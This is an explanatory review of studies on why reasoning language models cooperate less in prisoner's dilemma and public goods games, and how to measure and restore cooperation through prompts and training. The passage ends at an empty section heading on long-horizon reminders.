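# Restoring cooperation in reasoning language models through prompts and training

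## The games and the loss of cooperation

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all players do worse if nobody cooperates. Economists and psychologists have used such games for decades to study how people behave when self-interest and the common good conflict. Researchers now run them on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies have begun to let these models negotiate, buy and settle disputes for people. Several studies found that models that reason at length before acting cooperate less than models that answer straight away. Other researchers have since tried to restore cooperation without switching off the reasoning. Some change the prompt, for instance by adding a reminder about the long run or other players' welfare. Others train the model further with changed rewards.

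### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players decide simultaneously, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect (take the selfish option). The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on several games, including this one with these payoffs. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

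| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. In game theory terms, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, gives the general definition. Player i's action a strictly dominates action a′ if u_i(a, a₋ᵢ) > u_i(a′, a₋ᵢ) for every possible a₋ᵢ, where u_i is player i's payoff and a₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone else.

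Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. A player who alone switches from defecting to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. Experimenters often use other numbers, but the dilemma remains as long as the four payoffs keep the same order.

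### The public goods game

The public goods game puts the same conflict to a group. Each player starts with some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally, including among those who put nothing in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of player i as

payoff_i = (e − c_i) + α(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / N

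where e is the starting amount, c_i is what player i contributes, N is the number of players and α is the multiplier, which lies between 1 and N.

In the paper's public goods game, seven players start with 20 tokens each, and contributions to the pool are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If everyone contributes everything, the pool grows from 140 tokens to 224 and each player receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If six players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool grows from 120 tokens to 192 and each share is about 27.4. The six contributors finish with 27.4 and the free-rider with 47.4. Each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 of a token, to the player who gave it, so contributing nothing is the dominant choice even though the group gains 0.6 of a token for each one contributed.

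### One round or many

In a one-shot game, a player who cares only about their own points defects, because defection is the dominant strategy. Repetition can change this, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. How much it changes depends on whether the players know when the game ends. If they do, a selfish player defects in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before then brings no future benefit, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round. Some people cooperate anyway. Affonso cites research that found 10 to 20% cooperation in the final round of such games, and a meta-analysis that found about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

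If players don't know when the game will end, cooperation can be the selfish choice. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. With the payoffs above, cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is one half or more, which means the game lasts two rounds or longer on average. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as Tewolde and colleagues point out for repeated play in general.

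A cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player takes the cooperative option, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the game and the instructions. A model that defects in a single-round game after being told to maximise its own points has done what the user asked. If it keeps defecting in a long game with a partner willing to cooperate, it earns fewer points than it could by cooperating.

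### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. Ordinary models can also write a chain of thought when prompted to.

Researchers can measure the effect of reasoning on cooperation by making an ordinary model reason step by step, by comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same company, or by running a single model with its thinking mode on and off. Comparing two models is the weakest method, because models released months apart differ in more than their reasoning.

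### The drop in the models of 2024 and 2025

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used all of these methods and ran 100 trials for each model in each game. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each, and each player contributes either everything or nothing. The pool is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back 50 points from their own 100.

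GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then made it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before its conclusion, and asked again whenever it wrote too few or too many. With five or six steps, the cooperation rate fell by roughly 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In another condition, they showed the model its first answer and asked it to reconsider, which lowered the rate by 57.7%.

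Next they compared five pairs of models. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials, first without reasoning and then with it. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who receives double.

| Without / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 (OpenAI) | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash-Thinking (Google) | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
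| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on (Anthropic) | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on (Alibaba) | 100 / 0 | 64 / 0 |

Cooperation falls in all ten comparisons, but by very different amounts. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B comparisons should be the cleanest, since each compares one model with thinking on and off, yet their results are near opposite ends of the range. In the public goods game, Claude made six fewer contributions with thinking on, while Qwen made none. DeepSeek-V3 had almost no cooperation to lose in the prisoner's dilemma, where it defected in 97 trials without any reasoning training. This is a reason not to treat defection as a mark of reasoning models alone.

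Li and Shirado also tested whether models would spend points to punish a player who behaves badly, since punishment helps sustain cooperation among people. The pattern here is less regular. When a bystander could punish a thief, GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Three features of the design affect how to interpret these results. Each trial is a single decision, but the prompt describes future interaction as uncertain, so the games are not strictly one-shot and a selfish player could have a reason to cooperate. The prompt also sets no goal, so the rates measure what the models do by default. The cooperative choice was always Option A. Li and Shirado concede that they should have shuffled the order, though a preference for the first option can hardly explain why the same Qwen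 model's rate goes from 100 to 0.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar gap over a longer game. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of the public goods game with the values above. Before each round, every agent joins a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning group receive another 20 tokens a round, which they can keep or spend on each other. One token buys a reward of one token or a punishment that takes three from the target. The agents see the last five rounds, cannot talk, and get new labels every round, so none can build a reputation. As in Li and Shirado's study, the prompts set no goal. Counting the second 20 tokens, an agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes. The design follows an experiment with human players, who contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average.

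| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding decisions (5 tokens or fewer) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 30% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 7% | 43.71 |
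| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% | 39.83 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the five versions of reasoning models. However, the main contrast, between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, compares models from different companies. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, the most closely related pair, is smaller, at 4.5 tokens. Because of cost, the figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each, while the rest come from five. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the game with other parameters and a narrative prompt for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and the difference held up.

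The three rows for o3-mini are harder to interpret. OpenAI lets users choose how much this model reasons, and at higher settings it contributed more on average but earned less. At high reasoning the agents averaged 36.95 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had by contributing nothing. Punishment is the likely cause, because each punishment costs the two agents involved a total of four tokens, and this setting had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards in the study. The result shows that contributions can rise while the group gets poorer, though one run is weak evidence for anything broader.

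### Contrary results and newer models

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these two studies, and later results suggest that the drop is common but not universal. Affonso's study of 25 models includes three comparisons between a version that thinks and one that does not. Across ten cooperation games, most of which lasted ten rounds with the end announced in advance, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of decisions without thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek's rate rose from 31.0% for V3 to 36.6% for R1, although Li and Shirado had found a fall to zero between the same two models.

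The DeepSeek result is modest, as the 95% confidence intervals for R1 and V3 overlap slightly. Oddly, R1's extra cooperation went to partners who had just defected. R1 cooperated after 22.8% of a partner's defections, compared with 8.8% for V3, but after a partner had cooperated, it was slightly less likely than V3 to do the same (50.7% compared with 54.8%).

The differences between Affonso's games and Li and Shirado's seem to matter a great deal. Gemini 2.0 Flash without thinking gave its points away in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas. In Affonso's games it cooperated in only 8.3% of decisions, and in 12.8% of opening rounds, before any partner could have provoked it. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters in shuffled order, stated the number of rounds, and set the models against each other and against fixed strategies. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving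 points to a partner and did not specify whether play would continue. It is impossible to tell which difference is responsible. But a model that nearly always cooperates under one set of instructions can nearly always defect under another, with no change in its reasoning, so a fall in cooperation measured under one prompt may not appear under another.

Among the newest models Affonso tested, several of them released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of decisions, GPT-5.4 in 48.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7% and GPT-5.3 in 23.0%. Each played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Affonso did not run them with and without thinking, so these figures don't show whether thinking reduced cooperation. Across all the models tested, the company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning capability did.

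Tewolde and colleagues found a starker result in four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at low reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B, and the older GPT-4o. The recent models all defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. Average payoffs were 7% of the way from the payoff for universal defection to the payoff for full cooperation.

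Tewolde and colleagues conclude that ordinary models now also fail to cooperate, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They asked every model except the non-reasoning Gemini to write a chain of thought, and Li and Shirado had already shown that this request is enough to push GPT-4o towards defection. Only Gemini 3 Flash answered without reasoning, and it defected too. The prompt also told every model to maximise its own points, which makes defection the right answer in a one-shot dilemma. When the same models played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, average payoffs rose to 59% of the distance.

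The most recent test, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), used longer games. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Half of the partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often letting a defection pass. The other half were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating while they took the larger share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56.7% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54.4% and Gemini 3 in 52.3%. Among the ordinary models of the previous generation, Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8% and GPT-4o in 42.9%. Cooperation did not generally drop between generations in this test, and OpenAI's newer model cooperated more than its predecessor.

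Within these averages, the newer models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners but only 17.7% with extortionate ones. De Melo and colleagues also ran a control, the harmony game, in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated every time, the older ones only about 60% of the time. Since the older models often failed to cooperate even when it was clearly the better choice, some of their cooperation in the dilemma may also have had little to do with the payoffs.

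The comparison across generations is weak because the two groups of models differ in training data, size and safety tuning as well as in reasoning, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but left that request out of the older models' main runs because asking for explanations can change behaviour. They think a clean test would use one fixed model, switch its extended thinking on and off, and gradually vary the amount of thinking.

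## Deciding what counts as restored cooperation, and measuring it

Anyone trying to restore cooperation in a reasoning model first has to decide what counts as restored. They can choose from at least five targets, and a model can meet one while missing the others.

The most obvious target is a high cooperation rate, since that is what fell in the experiments above. Conditional cooperation is a stricter target, which requires the model to cooperate with partners who cooperate and withdraw from those who don't. Group payoff measures points instead of choices, and is high when the players together earn close to the most the game allows. Resistance to exploitation concerns the model's own points. A model is exploitable if it keeps cooperating with a partner who defects, and so earns fewer points than that partner. Finally, the model should still solve maths problems and write code as well as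 before, because an intervention that restores cooperation by damaging the reasoning is little better than switching the reasoning off.

Li and Shirado found one of these conflicts when they put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of a public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. A test that only compared a model's score with its partners' scores would therefore favour o1, even though groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

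### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The targets are easiest to tell apart in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Always-cooperate and always-defect make the same choice every round, while tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Each cell below gives the row player's total payoff.

| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
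|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

In a ten-round match, always-cooperate scores 0 against always-defect, which earns 5 a round and finishes with 50. Tit-for-tat also gets 0 in the first round against always-defect, but it then defects and earns 1 in each of the other nine, so it loses 9 to 14. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 a round and finish with 30 each, while two defectors finish with 10 each.

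A player with a cooperation rate of 100% can earn a payoff of either 30 or zero. Tit-for-tat's rate is 100% with another tit-for-tat player and 10% with a defector, so the rate depends as much on the partner as on the strategy.

Group payoff can also mislead, because it can be higher when a player is exploited than when that player resists. Over ten rounds, always-cooperate and always-defect earn 50 points between them, while tit-for-tat and always-defect earn only 23. The same problem appears with trained language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth more to one of them. Agents trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9 points each per round when they played each other, and agents trained on their own rewards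 averaged 27.5. When one agent of each kind played together, the agent trained on the sum averaged 17.5 and the other 50.6. Their total of 68.1 is higher than the 55 earned by two agents trained on their own rewards, but the agent trained on the sum did worse than either of those two. Reporting each player's payoff separately avoids this problem.

Averages over several partners depend on which partners the tester picks. If each strategy in the table plays all three once, always-defect scores highest with 74 points, followed by tit-for-tat with 69 and always-cooperate with 60. Without the always-cooperate partner, tit-for-tat leads with 39, and always-defect drops to last with 24. A claim that a model earned more after an intervention therefore needs a list of the partners.

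Tit-for-tat isn't a perfect standard either. A partner who knows that the game ends after round ten can cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the last, and win 32 to 27. Any strategy that opens by cooperating risks losing a round, so resisting exploitation has to mean keeping the loss small.

### Generous and extortionate partners

Partners that always cooperate or always defect make good probes because the results are easy to interpret, but most partners are less consistent. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how language models behave in repeated social dilemmas, uses four scripted partners that sometimes cooperate and sometimes don't. They follow zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. A player using such a strategy cooperates with a fixed probability for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. The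 probabilities are chosen so that the two players' average payoffs over a long game have a fixed linear relationship, whatever the other player does.

An extortionate player uses this to take most of the gains. In the strong version, for every point the partner earns above the mutual-defection payoff, the extortioner earns three above it. A generous player uses it instead to bear most of the loss when the pair falls short of full cooperation. The table gives the probability that each scripted partner cooperates.

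| Scripted partner | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner cooperated | After only the model cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 |
| Mild extortion | 0 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 |
| Mild generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 |

Jung and colleagues ran 50 episodes of 30 rounds against each partner and computed two measures. The gap, which they call regime discrimination, is

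Δ_reg = p(C | generous partners) − p(C | extortionate partners)

where p(C) is the model's cooperation rate. The drop after exploitation is

ρ_drop = p(C | CC) − p(C | CD)

where CC means that both players cooperated in the previous round, and CD that the model cooperated and the partner defected. Anyone reproducing this should watch the notation, because the paper's list of partner probabilities puts the partner's move first and the two measures put the model's move first. Mixing them up swaps CD with DC.

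Always-cooperate has a gap of 0 and a drop of 0. Always-defect also has a gap of 0, but its drop is undefined because it never cooperates and so never reaches CC or CD. Tit-for-tat has a drop of exactly 1. With a generous partner, both players cooperate in every round, so tit-for-tat's cooperation rate is 100%. An extortionate partner opens by defecting, and tit-for-tat defects in response in round two. If the extortioner cooperates in that round, the pair are back where they started in round three. Otherwise both defect until the end. Over 30 rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates about 7% of the time with the strong extortioner and 15% with the mild one, which gives a gap of about 0.89.

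| | Gap (Δ_reg) | Drop (ρ_drop) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 0 | undefined |
| Tit-for-tat | +0.89 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B (ordinary) | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary) | −0.12 | −0.28 |

A gap near zero is ambiguous because a model that always cooperates and a model that always defects both produce it, so reports should always include the two cooperation rates along with the gap. The drop is also hard to estimate for a model that seldom cooperates, because there are few rounds to estimate it from.

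It is also unclear whether a larger gap is better. Against either kind of zero-determinant partner, cooperating in every round earns the most points, apart from a possible gain from defecting in the last round. Over 30 rounds with the strong extortioner, always-cooperate earns about 55 points on average, tit-for-tat about 32 and always-defect exactly 30. The extortioner earns about 113 against always-cooperate and 37 against tit-for-tat. Jung and colleagues prompt the model to maximise its own total score. A model that did this perfectly would cooperate with all four partners and have a gap close to zero, which Jung and colleagues would call passive compliance.

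The scripted partners come from an experiment with people, whose results provide a rough yardstick. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds for money, each against one of the four programmes. The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with generous partners and 34.2% with extortionate ones, a gap of 33.5 percentage points. The researchers interpret the lower cooperation with extortionate partners as punishment. A student who cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner gave up about 1.1 cents a round and cost the extortioner 2.9 cents.

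People don't always cooperate more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. In a later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the games were longer and the players knew that they faced a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about equally with both kinds of partner. A small gap can therefore come from a player having learned which choices earn the most points, while a large gap can come from caring about fairness. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested have a gap of about 0.74, far above the students' figure. Whether that's desirable depends on whether the person deploying the model wants it to earn points or refuse unfair deals.

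### Running the comparison

An evaluation needs a baseline for the same model with reasoning on and off, under the same prompt, to show whether there is any cooperation to restore. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, Qwen3-30B made 64 contributions without reasoning and none with it, so an intervention that brought it back to 32 would have recovered half the loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only six fewer contributions with reasoning, so the same calculation for it would be mostly noise. The evaluation should also record how long the model reasons. Li and Shirado measured an average response time of 25.89 seconds for o1 and 1.85 for GPT-4o. If an added instruction makes the model cooperate and also cuts its reasoning to a few lines, it may have worked by switching the reasoning off.

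A study that tests a sentence added to the prompt also needs a control reminder, which is a sentence of the same length and tone that carries no advice, as well as a prompt with no added sentence. Jung and colleagues tested a 27-word reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the best total, but compared it only with a prompt that had no reminder. We therefore can't tell how much any extra sentence beginning "Keep in mind" would have done. A suitable control might be "Keep in mind that the points each player earned so far will appear in the same format, in the same place, at the start of every round."

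How the rest of the prompt is written can affect cooperation more than the intervention does. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told models that they were strategic players trying to maximise their payoff, and varied only the layout of this description. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a plain paragraph. The difference was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

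Other changes that look harmless also affect cooperation. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project with the same rules, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7% of decisions, although the second figure comes from a single run. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation, pooled over five models, varied by about 15 points across ten rescalings of the payoffs. The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt, though the templates differed in wording too.

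An evaluation should test several paraphrases of the prompt, each with and without the intervention, and report the spread of results. An improvement of 20 points is unconvincing if rewording the rules moves the baseline by as much. Ye and colleagues suggest deciding on the claim and the list of variations before running any tests, then limiting the claim to the conditions and models in which it held.

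Tests of cooperation should rename the actions as well as hide the game's name. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four ordinary models play 50 rounds against themselves, answering without reasoning. The three larger models cooperated in at least 89% of rounds whenever the options were called Cooperate and Defect, even with the game's name removed and the payoffs rescaled. Their rates fell to 52%, 36% and 47% when the options were renamed Circle and Square. The smallest model cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and in 51% when it did not, with large differences between runs.

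Some of what looks like a response to incentives is evidently a response to familiar words. An intervention that contains the word "cooperate" may work for that reason alone. Piche and colleagues call the options A and B, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls them Blue and Yellow. Jung and colleagues leave out the name of the game in their repeated version but keep the letters C and D, which a model could easily recognise. An evaluation should also shuffle the order of the options and use the same neutral labels in the baseline and treated conditions.

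A drawback of neutral labels is that an abstract game may be less like the situations in which people will use the model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories raised the share of choices matching the selfish equilibrium in two kinds of game by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models. When the stories were removed and only the payoffs remained, most models defected in 490 prisoner's dilemmas. It's worth running a realistic version alongside the abstract one and reporting both.

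### Counting and intervals

The independent unit is the episode, meaning one complete game, because rounds within a game depend on each other. A pair that falls into mutual defection in round three of 30 will probably defect for the remaining 27, and those 27 decisions are closer to one observation than to 27. If r is the average correlation between two rounds of the same episode, then N decisions in episodes of m rounds are worth about

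N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Fifty episodes of 30 rounds contain 1,500 decisions, but with r at one half they are worth about 97. Hilbe and colleagues count each student's whole game as one observation, and Ye and colleagues count each run, with 30 runs per condition. A simple way to get an interval is to compute one cooperation rate per episode, resample whole episodes with replacement many times, and take the range that covers 95% of the results. When copies of a model play each other, the whole group counts as one unit. If the intervention is further training, the training run is a unit too, since the same recipe can give different models. Piche and colleagues trained eight agents from different random seeds for this reason.

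Even with independent trials, 100 is not many. In Li and Shirado's public goods game o1 contributed in 20 trials out of 100. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with p = 0.2, n = 100 and z = 1.96, which comes to roughly 13% to 29%. If a new prompt brought the count to 30 out of 100, the 10-point improvement would have an interval of about −2 to +22 points, so the prompt might have done nothing. Most of the changes that Li and Shirado found when they compared models were much larger than this, but the effect of a reminder might not be.

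The final check is to run ordinary reasoning benchmarks, such as maths, science and coding questions, before and after the intervention. The second run should use the added sentence or the newly trained weights, with reasoning switched on. Piche and colleagues, who evaluated their agents on games, report that in their less successful training runs the agents' use of language drifted and the agents often failed to follow the required answer format. Subtler damage might never show up in a game where the answer is one letter. The benchmark also needs enough questions to detect a loss. At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.5 points either way.

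### Obedience or a changed policy

A model that cooperates because the prompt says "cooperate" is following an instruction, whereas a model with a changed policy has a different rule for choosing moves, which it can apply in situations the instruction doesn't cover. The two are hard to tell apart in the game the instruction was written for.

Piche and colleagues told an untrained Qwen-2.5-7B to play A in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and then copy the other player's last move, adding that this was crucial. The model played something close to tit-for-tat. They wrote similar prompts for two negotiation games, explaining what cooperating and defecting would mean in each, but the model did not cooperate robustly. Copying a letter is easy, but the negotiation games required the model to compare how much each player valued the items and judge whether its partner had been fair. A larger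 model might have managed this, so the model may have failed for lack of ability, but its success in the first game didn't show a general capacity for reciprocity.

One test is to change the partner. A model that simply obeys an instruction to cooperate will keep cooperating with a partner that always defects and earn nothing over ten rounds, while a model that reciprocates will lose little beyond the first round. A harder test, which Piche and colleagues also use, is to train a second model to exploit the one being tested.

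Changing the game can also separate the two. A reminder about the long run gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in a game that the prompt describes as a single round with a stranger. If cooperation rises there as much as it does over 30 rounds, the model is probably responding to the reminder as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Tests on other games, with other names for the moves, do the same for a trained model. An effect that appears in a game the model was never trained or tuned on is called zero-shot transfer, and it's better evidence of a changed policy than any score on the original game.

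Reading the chain of thought can help, though it is not a reliable record of what caused the model's choice. If the model repeats the reminder and then cooperates, that suggests obedience. If it works out how the partner will react to a defection, and cooperates only where that reaction would leave it worse off, its behavior is at least consistent with a policy, which the experimenter can check by changing how the partner reacts.

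## Prompts about the long run and reciprocity

The easiest way to restore cooperation is to add a sentence or two to the prompt, since this requires no access to the model's weights. Some prompts remind the model that the game continues or that others will see its choices. Other prompts give it a rule for responding to its partner, such as tit-for-tat. Tewolde and colleagues object that prompting for cooperation depends on well-meaning users or developers. This objection is weaker here, because these prompts don't instruct the model to care about anyone else's points, and even a selfish user in a long game could want them.

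### The one-round calculation

Jung and colleagues found that Qwen3's chains of thought contain the mistake these prompts target. In round three of a 30-round game, Qwen3 let p stand for the probability that its partner would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points on average in that round and defecting would earn 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always larger, so it defected. In round 14 it estimated from the earlier rounds that p was about 0.5, got 1.5 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and defected again. Jung and colleagues call the pattern frequent but print only these two examples.

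The algebra is correct, and it gives the right answer for a selfish player in a single round. The mistake is to treat p, the partner's chance of cooperating, as fixed when the partner's next move depends on what Qwen3 does now. For example, the strongly generous partner in Jung and colleagues' test cooperates with a probability of 0.364 after a round in which both players defected. If Qwen3 cooperates then, it gives up p + 1 points on average, or about 1.4. But the partner then cooperates for certain in the following round, instead of with a probability of 0.364 at most. This gains Qwen3 about 2.5 points on average even if it goes straight back to defecting, so looking one round further ahead reverses the answer.

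The mistake lowers a player's score over a full game. A player who defects in all 30 rounds earns about 69 points on average with the strongly generous partner and 50 with the mildly generous one, while a player who always cooperates earns 90 with either.

### How long the future has to be

The correct calculation covers the whole expected game. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, which here are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The one-half threshold for a partner who never forgives a defection is then one case of the general rule

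δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where δ is again the probability of another round. The threshold is also one half with the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues and de Melo and colleagues used.

A forgiving partner makes defection more tempting. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, so the other player can alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn 5 and 0 in alternate rounds. Cooperating throughout does at least as well as this only when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). With these payoffs the threshold is two thirds, so the game has to last at least three rounds on average instead of two.

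Some models do this kind of reasoning unprompted. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model playing with the same payoffs and a 25% chance that the game would end after each round. After its partner had cooperated six times in a row, Gemini wrote that the partner was either an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocal player such as tit-for-tat. It concluded that defecting would earn 5 points now but probably bring retaliation, and that the gain from continued cooperation "far outweighs" the one-time gain.

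That is true only if retaliation is permanent. With δ at 0.75, cooperating throughout is worth 12 points, and defecting forever against an unforgiving partner is worth 8. But a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gets 11.75, nearly as much as by cooperating throughout. Defecting forever against an unconditional cooperator is worth 20. A selfish player should therefore test the partner with one defection unless it is about 96% sure that the partner will retaliate. Reasoning about the long run gives such a player a strong reason to cooperate, but only with partners who punish defection.

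### Games with a known end

These thresholds assume that nobody knows which round is the last. Tewolde and colleagues make this a condition for rational cooperation and use a weighted coin flip after every round to decide whether to play another. If two selfish players know which round is the last, backward induction leads them to defect from the start, even if they are reminded of the total score.

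Jung and colleagues told their agents at the start of the prompt that the game "will last exactly H rounds", where H is 30 in these matches. The prompt also specified that the co-player stays the same and that the goal is to maximise the total score over the episode. The reminder they later added therefore gave the model no new information about the game. If it worked, it did so by getting the model to use facts already in the prompt.

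The reminder still holds when the players know which round is last, because the backward-induction argument for defecting assumes that the partner reasons backward too. Against a tit-for-tat partner over 30 rounds, always defecting earns 34 points, always cooperating earns 90, and cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 92. A player who thinks its partner may well reciprocate should cooperate for nearly the whole game.

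De Melo and colleagues' 20-round games show how the newer models handle this. The models knew the number of rounds, since one of Gemini 3's explanations mentions that 19 rounds remain. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 runs, GPT-5.2 defected in all 90, and Gemini 3 cooperated in 55. GPT-5.2's choice earns 7 points instead of 5, and the partner can't retaliate because no round follows. But the three models together cooperated in 91.2% of all rounds with generous partners, so defection at the end did not lead to widespread defection in earlier rounds. De Melo and colleagues point out that a counterpart who knows which model it is facing could time its own defection accordingly.

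In a game that really has only one round, the calculation with 3p and 4p + 1 leaves nothing out, so there is no mistake for a reminder about the long run to correct. Anyone using such a prompt should first check that the model's real task involves repeated dealings with the same partner, or at least a record that later partners will see.

### The long-horizon reminder

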